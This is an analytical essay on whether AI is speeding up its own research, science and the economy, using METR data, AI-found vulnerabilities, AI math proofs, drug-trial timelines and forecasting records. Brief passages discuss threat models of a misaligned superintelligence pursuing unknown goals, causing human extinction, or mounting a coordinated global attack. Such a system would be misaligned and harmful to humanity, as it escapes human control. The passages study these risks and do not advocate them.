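Gains on particular tasks can be far larger than the gain in overall progress. Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from roughly threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. These figures came out days after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and nobody outside the company had audited them.

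Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI uses code-running agents to train, evaluate and secure its future models, but that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Udinmwen reports that the agents finish nearly half of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

That share does not translate directly into a speed-up. Research would go twice as fast if AI did half of all the work instantly and people did the rest in sequence at their old speed. But staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and someone has to check the results and redo the failures. Longer projects also involve decisions that don't come up in tasks lasting a few hours.

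Google also reports using AI for nearly all of its coding, technical design and search for research ideas, though the extent varies by task. This doesn't show how much AI speeds up the research.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of acceleration. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, this share rose at Anthropic from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, but METR estimates that the company's overall pace only about doubled.

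Even a doubled pace would not show that r is above 1, because AI does not yet drive the loop by itself: people still do part of the research, and companies keep adding computers. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. The best evidence that the loop was strengthening would be a speed-up that kept growing, from two times to three and then four, while computing power grew no faster than before.

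### Data that would settle the question

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Companies could measure this rate by recording how much computing power each new model needs to complete the same research tasks to the same standard.

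AI companies could also publish more of what they already record. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and estimated how far AI has automated each, but it has released only totals. The full list would show whether AI is taking over the tasks that people still do, or whether a few of them barely change from one model to the next. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computers for experiments and computers that run AI researchers. With those figures, Whitfill and Wu would not have had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

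Experiments could resolve some of the uncertainty. A company could give similar teams of AI researchers different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. If teams with a tenth of the computing power found nearly as many improvements, and those improvements also worked in the largest models, a shortage of computing power for experiments probably wouldn't stop AI research from speeding itself up. If those teams found only about a tenth as many, adding more AI researchers would do little until the company had more computing power.

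## Whether discovery and the economy have sped up so far

Even if AI companies improve their models twice as fast as before, everyone else gains only if those models lead to more discoveries and people turn the discoveries into things they can use. Public records offer a rough check on both steps.

### METR's search for a change of pace

In August 2026, METR published *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a study of every dated record of discoveries that its researchers could find. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including new inventions and faster versions of existing programs. For each record, they looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might start to show.

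This method avoids the difficulty of judging the importance of each of the many discoveries that AI companies announce. If AI adds a lot, the total should climb faster, whether AI works alone or helps a person. But the method misses whatever companies keep secret. AI agents also collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can use to break into a system. The yearly rates below assume that the rest of 2026 continues at the pace METR measured. (cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a library for encrypting it.)

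| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Danger probably increased less than these counts did, because the number of serious flaws generally rose less than the number of minor ones. The security company VulnCheck found that disclosures grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number of flaws attackers were known to have used grew by only 10%. Attackers may have no use for most of the new flaws, or may need more time to exploit them.

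It is also unclear how much of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft is due to AI. Some people who use AI to find a flaw may not say so. But companies may have spent more on older ways of searching because they feared attackers who use AI.

In mathematics, METR found that progress had probably sped up, though the change was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. So METR also checked five lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. In 2026, AI helped settle the Jacobian conjecture. It also helped settle one problem, and half of another, on a list kept by the mathematician Ben Green.

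Problems on such lists are solved too rarely to show much about whether discovery has sped up. Green's list had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, then two more and the half-solution in about eight months. At the earlier rate, the chance of three or more in eight months would still be about one in eight.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which here means making a program do the same job faster or better. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware, with no sign of a change. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as timetables, became 13% faster in its 2022 release and 0.6% faster in its 2025 release. AI set a record in a contest to train a small image classifier, cutting the time by 23%, but people had made bigger cuts before. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, AI's five contributions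 made up a fairly small share of the progress.

### What the autumn of 2026 changed

METR's findings on mathematics went out of date within weeks. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% of those it tried. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

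AI also settled several of the best-known questions in mathematics and computer science in eleven weeks:

| Announced in 2026 | What was proved | METR's August finding that it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down, with a singularity forming in finite time. | Only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had a solution. |
| 26 October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false: the logic problem 3-SAT does not need exponential time. | None, since METR had no record for this question. |
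| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true: the zeros that govern the spacing of prime numbers all lie on one line. | No solution on David Hilbert's list of 1900 involved AI. |
| 23 November | VP differs from VNP: no formula-like procedure of manageable length can compute a matrix's permanent. | None, for the same reason. |
| 24 November | A Fourier transform of N samples needs about N × √(log N) operations, instead of N × log N. | None directly, though it bears on optimisation. |
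| 24 November | Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, and no method can improve on that exponent. | The exponent showed no acceleration. |

All of these results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the Navier–Stokes proof. Willison (2026), under the same title, quotes the company as saying that its agents found the proof in about 88 hours and that the Lean version took another 17 hours.

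Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had already shared a draft proof of about 900 pages written without AI. If his proof is also correct, AI brought the answer forward by months rather than decades.

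Even so, one or two early solutions could not explain the whole rise. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a related change in what experts find remarkable. In November a computer scientist used AI to help settle a question about quantum computing. The answer would have been one of the top results of 2025 in its field, yet Aaronson had to remind himself that it had happened. David Harvey, who helped find the previous best method for multiplying large integers, writes that AI can now solve hard mathematical problems "far better than any human". His note, *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026), discusses a faster method from OpenAI's October release that most experts had thought impossible.

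The new results supersede only part of METR's finding on optimisation. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the matrix-multiplication exponent by a total of 0.0024, and AI then lowered it by 0.12, about 50 times as much. But the exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become arbitrarily large, and Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, expects no change in practical computing. Progress in Stockfish and Gurobi is measured by how well the programs run in practice, and nothing proved in the autumn makes either of them faster.

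The other new algorithms are just as far from use. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and an OpenAI paper both refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large.

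The Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners use constantly, could conceivably run faster. When N is a million, the new formula replaces a factor of 20 with one of roughly 4.5. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, concludes that even a perfect program could run only four to five times faster, and that hidden overheads such as moving data would probably matter more.

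People may still find uses for these proofs. OpenAI's first argument for the matrix exponent showed that a method exists but did not supply one. Four weeks later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit method. The autumn's results are strong evidence that AI can produce knowledge quickly, but so far they offer almost none that it produces technology quickly.

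### What research papers showed before the autumn

Most research has no list of open problems to count, so *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, June 2026) examined papers instead, using data on nearly all arXiv papers from the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000. It found little sign that science as a whole had sped up. The number of papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but the number in most other fields had grown only slightly. Papers did not contain noticeably more figures, tables or theorems than before ChatGPT.

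Established authors had their names on more papers each year. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the increase almost disappeared, because teams had grown.

In his most revealing test, Brand had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs for errors. If authors were using AI to check their work, the errors that AI can find should have become rarer. Instead, the error rate had, if anything, risen in 2025, and some of the mistakes were simple algebra. The test works even if the AI reviewer is imperfect, as long as it judges old and new papers alike.

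This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are slow to use the tools they have. Brand suggests other limits too: scientists have limited attention for checking what AI produces, laboratory tests take time, and the best models are expensive to run at scale. He also cites a software study in which AI increased the amount of code written more than tenfold but the number of finished releases far less.

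Much of Brand's data ends in 2025, before the models behind the 2026 results, so it is weak evidence about what those models can do. The number of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, which suggests that at least one field began to change soon after the period covered by that data.

### Drugs and new materials

Drug development shows how little faster thinking may achieve when most of the time goes into something else. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimated how long each stage usually takes and how often a drug gets through it:

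| Stage | Years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, then finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal tests before human trials | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1: safety, usually in a few dozen people | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2: first evidence that it works, often in a few hundred patients | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3: large trials to confirm the benefit | 2.5 | 70% |
| Submission to regulators, approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% |
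| Whole process | 13.5 | 4% |

If AI did all the work in the first row instantly, developing a drug would still take nine years, so the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would mean finishing every step in 16 months, less time than the step in the last row takes by itself.

AI has already shortened the first stage in some cases. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to go from a new target to a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. This was a small Phase 2 trial, and a drug at that point usually needs about four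 more years of development.

Another drug, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, has got further. The drug company Takeda reported success in its Phase 3 trials in December 2025. Its designers relied heavily on software that simulates how molecules bind to each other, so whether AI designed it depends on how broadly one defines AI. A drug normally reaches patients 18 months after it is submitted for approval, so one submitted at the beginning of 2026 would reach them in mid-2027. Neither drug is good evidence of what the AI of late 2026 can do, because their designers worked years earlier with much weaker systems.

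Better thinking could help more by choosing drugs that work. Two-thirds of drugs fail in Phase 2. If AI doubled the success rate there, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, even if each took just as long. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, an unusually high rate. About 40% passed Phase 2, which is close to the usual rate, but only ten had finished that phase, so the figure could easily change.

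Amodei's forecast for biology relies on running many such projects at once, for which companies would need far more patients, clinics and money.

Materials science has a similar gap between predicting materials and making them. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used AI to predict about 380,000 stable crystals that were new to science. By then, laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The same year, an automated laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, though other chemists argued that none was new. Even at the reported pace, the laboratory would need about 430 years to make all 380,000 crystals. Many laboratories could share the work, and nobody would want to make every crystal, but someone has to make a material before anyone can measure its strength or find out whether a factory could produce it cheaply.

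### The US economy in the third quarter of 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is about twice the long-run average. But the annual rate is based on a rise of about 1.1% over three months, and a single quarter can be unusually good for many reasons. Growth also exceeded 4% in the third quarter of 2023, when few firms made much use of AI.

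Part of the growth came from building AI rather than using it. The government revised its estimate upwards partly because of business investment, much of it in data centres.

Productivity is a better test, because it should rise if AI lets people get more done. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour rose 2.1% from a year earlier. That is above the 1.6% average since 2007 but below the 2.3% average for the six decades before that. It is also at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity growth did not pick up during 2026.

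These figures rule out a large effect on the economy so far, since a century of progress in a decade would require productivity to grow many times faster. The figures don't rule out a modest effect. If AI use rises by two percentage points of all working hours in a year, and saves a quarter of the time people spend with it, productivity rises by about half a percent, which would account for the whole difference between 2.1% and 1.6%. But productivity growth has often moved that much without AI, so the figures are just as consistent with no effect.

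They also do not show what the discoveries of 2026 will be worth. A drug that AI designed in November would normally not add to sales until late 2035, and a proof about prime numbers may never do so.

### Why some fields sped up and others did not

The most common explanation is that AI advances fastest where answers are quick and easy to check. A computer can check a Lean proof, and a working attack shows that a vulnerability is real, but testing a drug requires a trial that lasts years. Easy checking makes it easier to train a model, as with the crisp tasks in alignment research, and lets users discard the model's wrong answers.

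This explains the gap between mathematics and medicine well, but it doesn't explain METR's results on optimisation. Anyone can check whether a program is faster by running it, yet the optimisation records barely moved. Easy checking may be necessary for a sudden rise but not sufficient. How much room is left to improve may matter too. Programmers have been tuning Stockfish for more than a decade, whereas there was an enormous amount of old code that nobody had carefully searched for flaws.

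Spending could explain some of the difference. In April, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and no comparable sum seems to have gone into chess programs. But the rise in mathematics did not need that much. Leech and colleagues guess that each result in OpenAI's release cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost at most $4 million, excluding the model's development. In the contest to train a small language model, people have reportedly used a great deal of AI for little gain, so money isn't always the constraint.

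Secrecy is most plausible as an explanation in AI research, where companies gain by keeping better methods to themselves. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing leading AI models, which could slow public progress while the company's own researchers move faster. Secrecy cannot explain Stockfish's rate of progress, because its code is public, and a company like Gurobi benefits from advertising a faster product. It is an even weaker explanation in medicine, because a company must tell the regulator about a drug before selling it.

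AI has produced some real gains, but they are too small to stand out. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AI system AlphaEvolve had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%. All the other steps took as long as before, which limited the overall gain.

Poor data probably also hides some acceleration. Gurobi publishes one result a year, so METR could not have seen a change that began in January 2026. Vulnerability databases grow every day, so a doubling shows up within months. The longest list METR used records when people solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but its dates are unreliable. METR could not explain an apparent rise in solutions in 2024, before AI was solving many of the problems.

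Of these explanations, the effort of checking is the most convincing for the broad pattern, because it also fits how developers train the models. Optimisation is still unexplained, and METR calls it a puzzle. A flat record is weak evidence, though. Less than two months after METR had found no acceleration, the matrix exponent fell by 0.12.

### Observations that would favour each position

If a technology explosion is coming, it should reach the early stages of physical research first. The number of new drugs entering Phase 1 should rise several-fold within two or three years, and the success rate in Phase 2 should climb well above a third. Practical measures such as the speed of the Gurobi optimization solver should also improve faster. If factory robot installations doubled each year for a few years, that would be another clear sign, because the International Federation of Robotics counted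 542,000 in 2024, almost the same as in 2023.

Economists who stress weak links would expect discoveries made on computers to multiply while approvals and productivity hardly changed. They would also expect prices to shift. If clinical trials hold back medicine, for example, trial sites should become more expensive and take a growing share of research budgets as the cost of designing molecules falls.

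Slow adoption would look much the same in national statistics, but researchers could distinguish the two by comparing firms. If a new drug company built around AI brings medicines to patients in half the usual nine years, the main obstacle for its older rivals is their own way of working, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If the new company also needs nine years, the obstacle is the trials. Repeating Brand's test would also help, because errors that AI can easily find should soon disappear from new papers if scientists adopt the tools quickly.

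The pace of discovery is weaker evidence about alignment, but the quality of the discoveries could provide some. People who think the benefits depend on alignment would point to research by AI that passed its automatic checks but later turned out to be wrong or harmful in ways its users had not intended, especially if newer models produced more of it.

The number of security flaws that attackers actually use is the figure to follow for those who think alignment would not be enough. In the first half of 2026, it grew much more slowly than the number of flaws disclosed, which suggests that defenders were benefiting at least as much as attackers. If it began to grow faster than disclosures while AI systems were doing what their users asked, that would support the worry that obedient AI helps attackers more than defenders.

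## How far people can foresee the results

Watching for signs like these helps only if people know roughly what a speed-up would bring. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge started from Good's idea of machines that design better machines. He thought that beyond a certain point, people could not know what a world shaped by minds greater than their own would be like.

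### Speed, inventions and outcome

Vinge based his argument on how fast different creatures solve problems. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. People can imagine the results of an action before they try it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that could simulate results even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals. At that point, which he called the Singularity, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had noticed it first, because when they extrapolated carefully, they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

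Vinge argued that nobody can predict how fast the change will come, what such minds would invent, or how it will turn out. He expected it to come faster than any earlier technical revolution and to surprise people, perhaps including the researchers who set it off. The outcomes he considered ranged from human extinction to a golden age with near-immortality, and he thought even the best of them would be too strange to judge by ordinary ideas of good and evil.

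Any of these claims can be true without the others. Engineers used Moore's law to predict the improvement of chips for decades, but it didn't help them foresee that people would use the chips for social networks. Physicists, by contrast, can describe a fusion power station but have repeatedly been wrong about when one would be built. A patient can reasonably expect an operation to succeed without knowing what the surgeon will do.

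Vinge also made many predictions. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He expected machines to take over increasingly high-level work, and he expected laws against building them to fail because the competitive advantage was too great. The limit he saw on prediction therefore applies after superhuman minds arrive, and people can still reason about the period leading up to it.

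The limit of foresight may be further away than that. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from the "strong" kind, which thinks in ways people cannot. He doubted that a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would produce any human insight. The millions of AI researchers in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation are mostly of the weak kind. Many of their inventions would be ones people would have made anyway, only later. Vinge's claim about inventions applies fully only to superintelligence.

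### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess shows how an outcome can be predictable when the steps towards it are not. The standard rating system gives a player's expected share of the points as

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

where d is the player's lead in rating points. A lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. A spectator who knows only the ratings can therefore bet on the stronger player with confidence. But the same spectator could not write down that player's next ten moves. Anyone who could predict every move of a grandmaster could also play those moves, and would be just as strong. A few moves are still easy to guess, such as retaking a lost queen.

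The bet relies on the stronger player wanting to win. A grandmaster playing a child may want the child to win, or may want a quick draw in order to catch a train. If the spectator doesn't know what the grandmaster wants, he can conclude from the ratings only that the grandmaster will probably get it.

How well people can foresee the results depends partly on alignment, which is whether AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. If they do, someone who asks for a malaria vaccine can expect to get one, provided that one is possible, without understanding how the AI found it. If nobody knows a system's goals, the results become harder to foresee as the system becomes more capable, because fewer obstacles can keep it from achieving those goals.

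Some prediction is possible even then. Chess players with very different plans nearly all try to keep their queen, and computers and money help with nearly any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of extinction depends on this kind of reasoning. They claim that very few of the goals a superintelligence might have would let people survive, without claiming to know which goals it would have. Their prediction about the outcome is therefore one of the most confident anyone makes, although they accept most of what Vinge says about the inventions.

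Alignment alone would not make the future easy to predict. Many owners might have aligned systems but want incompatible things, and the outcome of a contest among several strong players is much harder to predict.

Chess is also a game in which extra skill nearly always helps, whereas in noughts and crosses any careful adult can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects on similar grounds to treating the physical world as a chessboard. Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, whoever plans it, and preparing a coordinated global attack without anyone noticing might be impossible. The objection is stronger for some tasks than others, because intelligence may do little to speed up freight, but an attack with a virus would require moving hardly any material.

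### Reasoning from incentives and history

Gulls know nothing about farming, but they follow ploughs because ploughs turn up worms. People might similarly predict some of what smarter minds do from the limits and incentives those minds face. (The gulls would still have no warning if the farmer sold the field for an airport.)

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to make such predictions. They debated, mainly on blogs in late 2008, whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind.

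Hanson looked for comparable cases. He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly used its tools to improve those same tools until it could dominate most industries. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. The closest real example of an UberTool was the team of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

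Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's case lacked enough recursion, meaning that too little of the team's work went back into making the team more capable. He thought this was why Engelbart did not take over the world as human brains had. He also objected when Hanson treated the size of a winner's lead as a measure of how "friendly" the winner would be, because a mind could be far more powerful than all others and still leave people alone, depending on what it valued.

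Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has clearly been proved right. Several companies now have models of similar ability, and all of them depend on large numbers of researchers, which fits Hanson's account better. But AI has only recently begun to do much of the research on AI, so the recursion that Yudkowsky described has hardly been tested.

Predictions based on historical cases can be dramatic. Hanson estimates that the world economy's doubling time fell about 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another fall of that size would cut it from the present 15 years to between three weeks and three months. But two earlier transitions are very little evidence for a third, and the method does not predict what the economy would produce.

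### Estimating one project at a time

In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho complain that people have given hardly any thought to how difficult particular technologies are to build, despite thinking hard about how good AI might become. They suggest choosing one technology and defining it precisely, making explicit assumptions about the AI (such as the number of systems, their speed and the machines they control), and then estimating the time or resources needed to build the technology.

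The only public example they know of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. He found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks. One can extend this to a Dyson sphere, a vast set of collectors that captures the Sun's entire energy output. Energy production would have to double about 44 times from today's level to reach that output.

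| Energy production reaches | Doublings | Time at four weeks each | Time at 2.5 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's level | 6.6 | 6 months | 17 years |
| all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 13.3 | 1 year | 33 years |
| the Sun's whole output | 44 | 3.4 years | 110 years |

The last row is very speculative, since Binder's design is not a plan for factories in space. The first two rows also assume that the robots already exist and that nobody objects to covering the planet in solar panels. But the table narrows a vague argument about superintelligence to how long an automated industrial system takes to copy itself, which engineers can study.

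Denain and Ho argue that a lower bound on what superintelligence could do is still useful, despite the usual objection that people estimating its abilities are like beginners guessing a grandmaster's moves. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop some technology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. But if the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, so the method can show that a technology could come soon but cannot rule it out. It also covers only technologies that somebody has already thought of.

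It has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets with liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got to space. His equation relates the speed a rocket gains to the speed of its exhaust:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Tsiolkovsky could tell which kind of rocket would be able to escape Earth long before anyone could build it. A rocket needs to reach about 11.2 km per second to escape. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 4.5 km per second, so the fuel has to weigh about 11 times as much as the rest of the rocket. Gunpowder gives perhaps 1 km per second, so the fuel would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much.

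He could not work out from the equation when rockets would get to space or what they would be used for. The first rocket to reach space was the V-2, a German weapon. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples, and that the failures might look much worse.

### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Recent forecasts are better documented. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months mostly took between six and 18.

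| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median, December 2024) | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters | AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
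| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% a year early |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but he gave it only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed it would fall partway back to the older trend. He also hadn't appreciated that on a steady exponential path, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

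Other forecasts expected progress too soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, in which AI research becomes fully automated during 2027. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later revised that estimate to roughly 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August, four were wrong because they expected changes too early, including the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Prominent predictions are a biased sample, but three of those four were about real-world work by AI, while the forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about tests.

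### Distant dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' date was 2047. Combining the experts' medians gives only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

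These dates seem late given what AI did in the autumn, but the definition is demanding. AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AI fell short in a single occupation, the date could come years after AI had taken over most research. The panel also expects major effects before then, with experts giving a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the invention of agriculture.

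The panel's nearer-term forecasts already look too slow. Experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. While the poll was still open, METR measured a model at just over three hours. If time horizons kept doubling at their recent pace, models would reach eight hours around November 2026. This is a reason to give the panel's 2050 date less weight, but it does not show that the date is wrong, because the difficulty of the last few occupations may have little to do with the length of software tasks.

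### From AI tests to technology as a whole

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* examined this step directly in a pilot survey of eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms.

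The experts gave a median of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, they nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. But they disagreed widely about what would follow. The experts put the chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, at over 18%, while the superforecasters put each below 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when asked to suppose that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast.

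With only 18 people, the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern is informative. Better evidence about AI brought the two groups together on the speed of AI progress and left them divided on its consequences. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that many disputes about AI are really philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, in which case another surprising test score will not settle them.

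Some forecasts about things other than tests had errors similar to those in Todd's table. AI companies earned more than forecasters expected, and AI went from exam questions to open problems in mathematics sooner than Todd had thought likely. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. That success is weak evidence about the future, because even a large error about AI revenue would barely show in GDP. Revenue of $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of US output.

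Misjudging when AI will gain an ability causes more error in predicting when later stages will start than in predicting how long they will take. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to learn to design good drugs in 2035, but it does so in 2027, and each drug still needs nine years of tests and approval. The drugs then arrive in 2036 instead of 2044. The forecaster was wrong by eight years about when AI could design the drugs and when they would arrive, but right about the nine years in between. Someone who saw only that AI had advanced faster than forecast might wrongly conclude that trials would go faster too.

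AI may also improve forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier. Alexander is less sure about conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another. Most questions about the effects of AGI are conditional, and nobody can score the answers until AGI exists.

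## Whether society can choose the pace and order of deployment

People have to decide how fast to build and deploy AI before anyone can check whether those forecasts were right. If they expect both large benefits and some chance of disaster, they need a way to weigh one against the other. They also need to be able to slow down, which is hard for one company or country while its rivals keep going.

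### How much risk faster growth could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when people should accept a risk of extinction in return for much higher living standards. A single comparison gives the main idea. Suppose AI will make everyone richer, but has a probability d of killing everyone instead. If death counts as zero, people who want the best expected outcome should use the AI when

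(1 − d) × utility of the richer life > utility of the present life

Utility means how much a life at a given level of consumption is worth to the person living it. Jones starts from a common estimate that a 40-year-old's life is worth about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, roughly six times what an average American consumes. If today's consumption is set to 1, the utility of life today is therefore 6.

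The answer then depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and a life at consumption c is worth 6 + ln(c), so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount however rich people already are. Economists often assume a higher γ, which means the value of extra consumption falls faster. When γ is 2, a life is worth 7 − 1/c, which approaches 7 as consumption grows but never reaches it.

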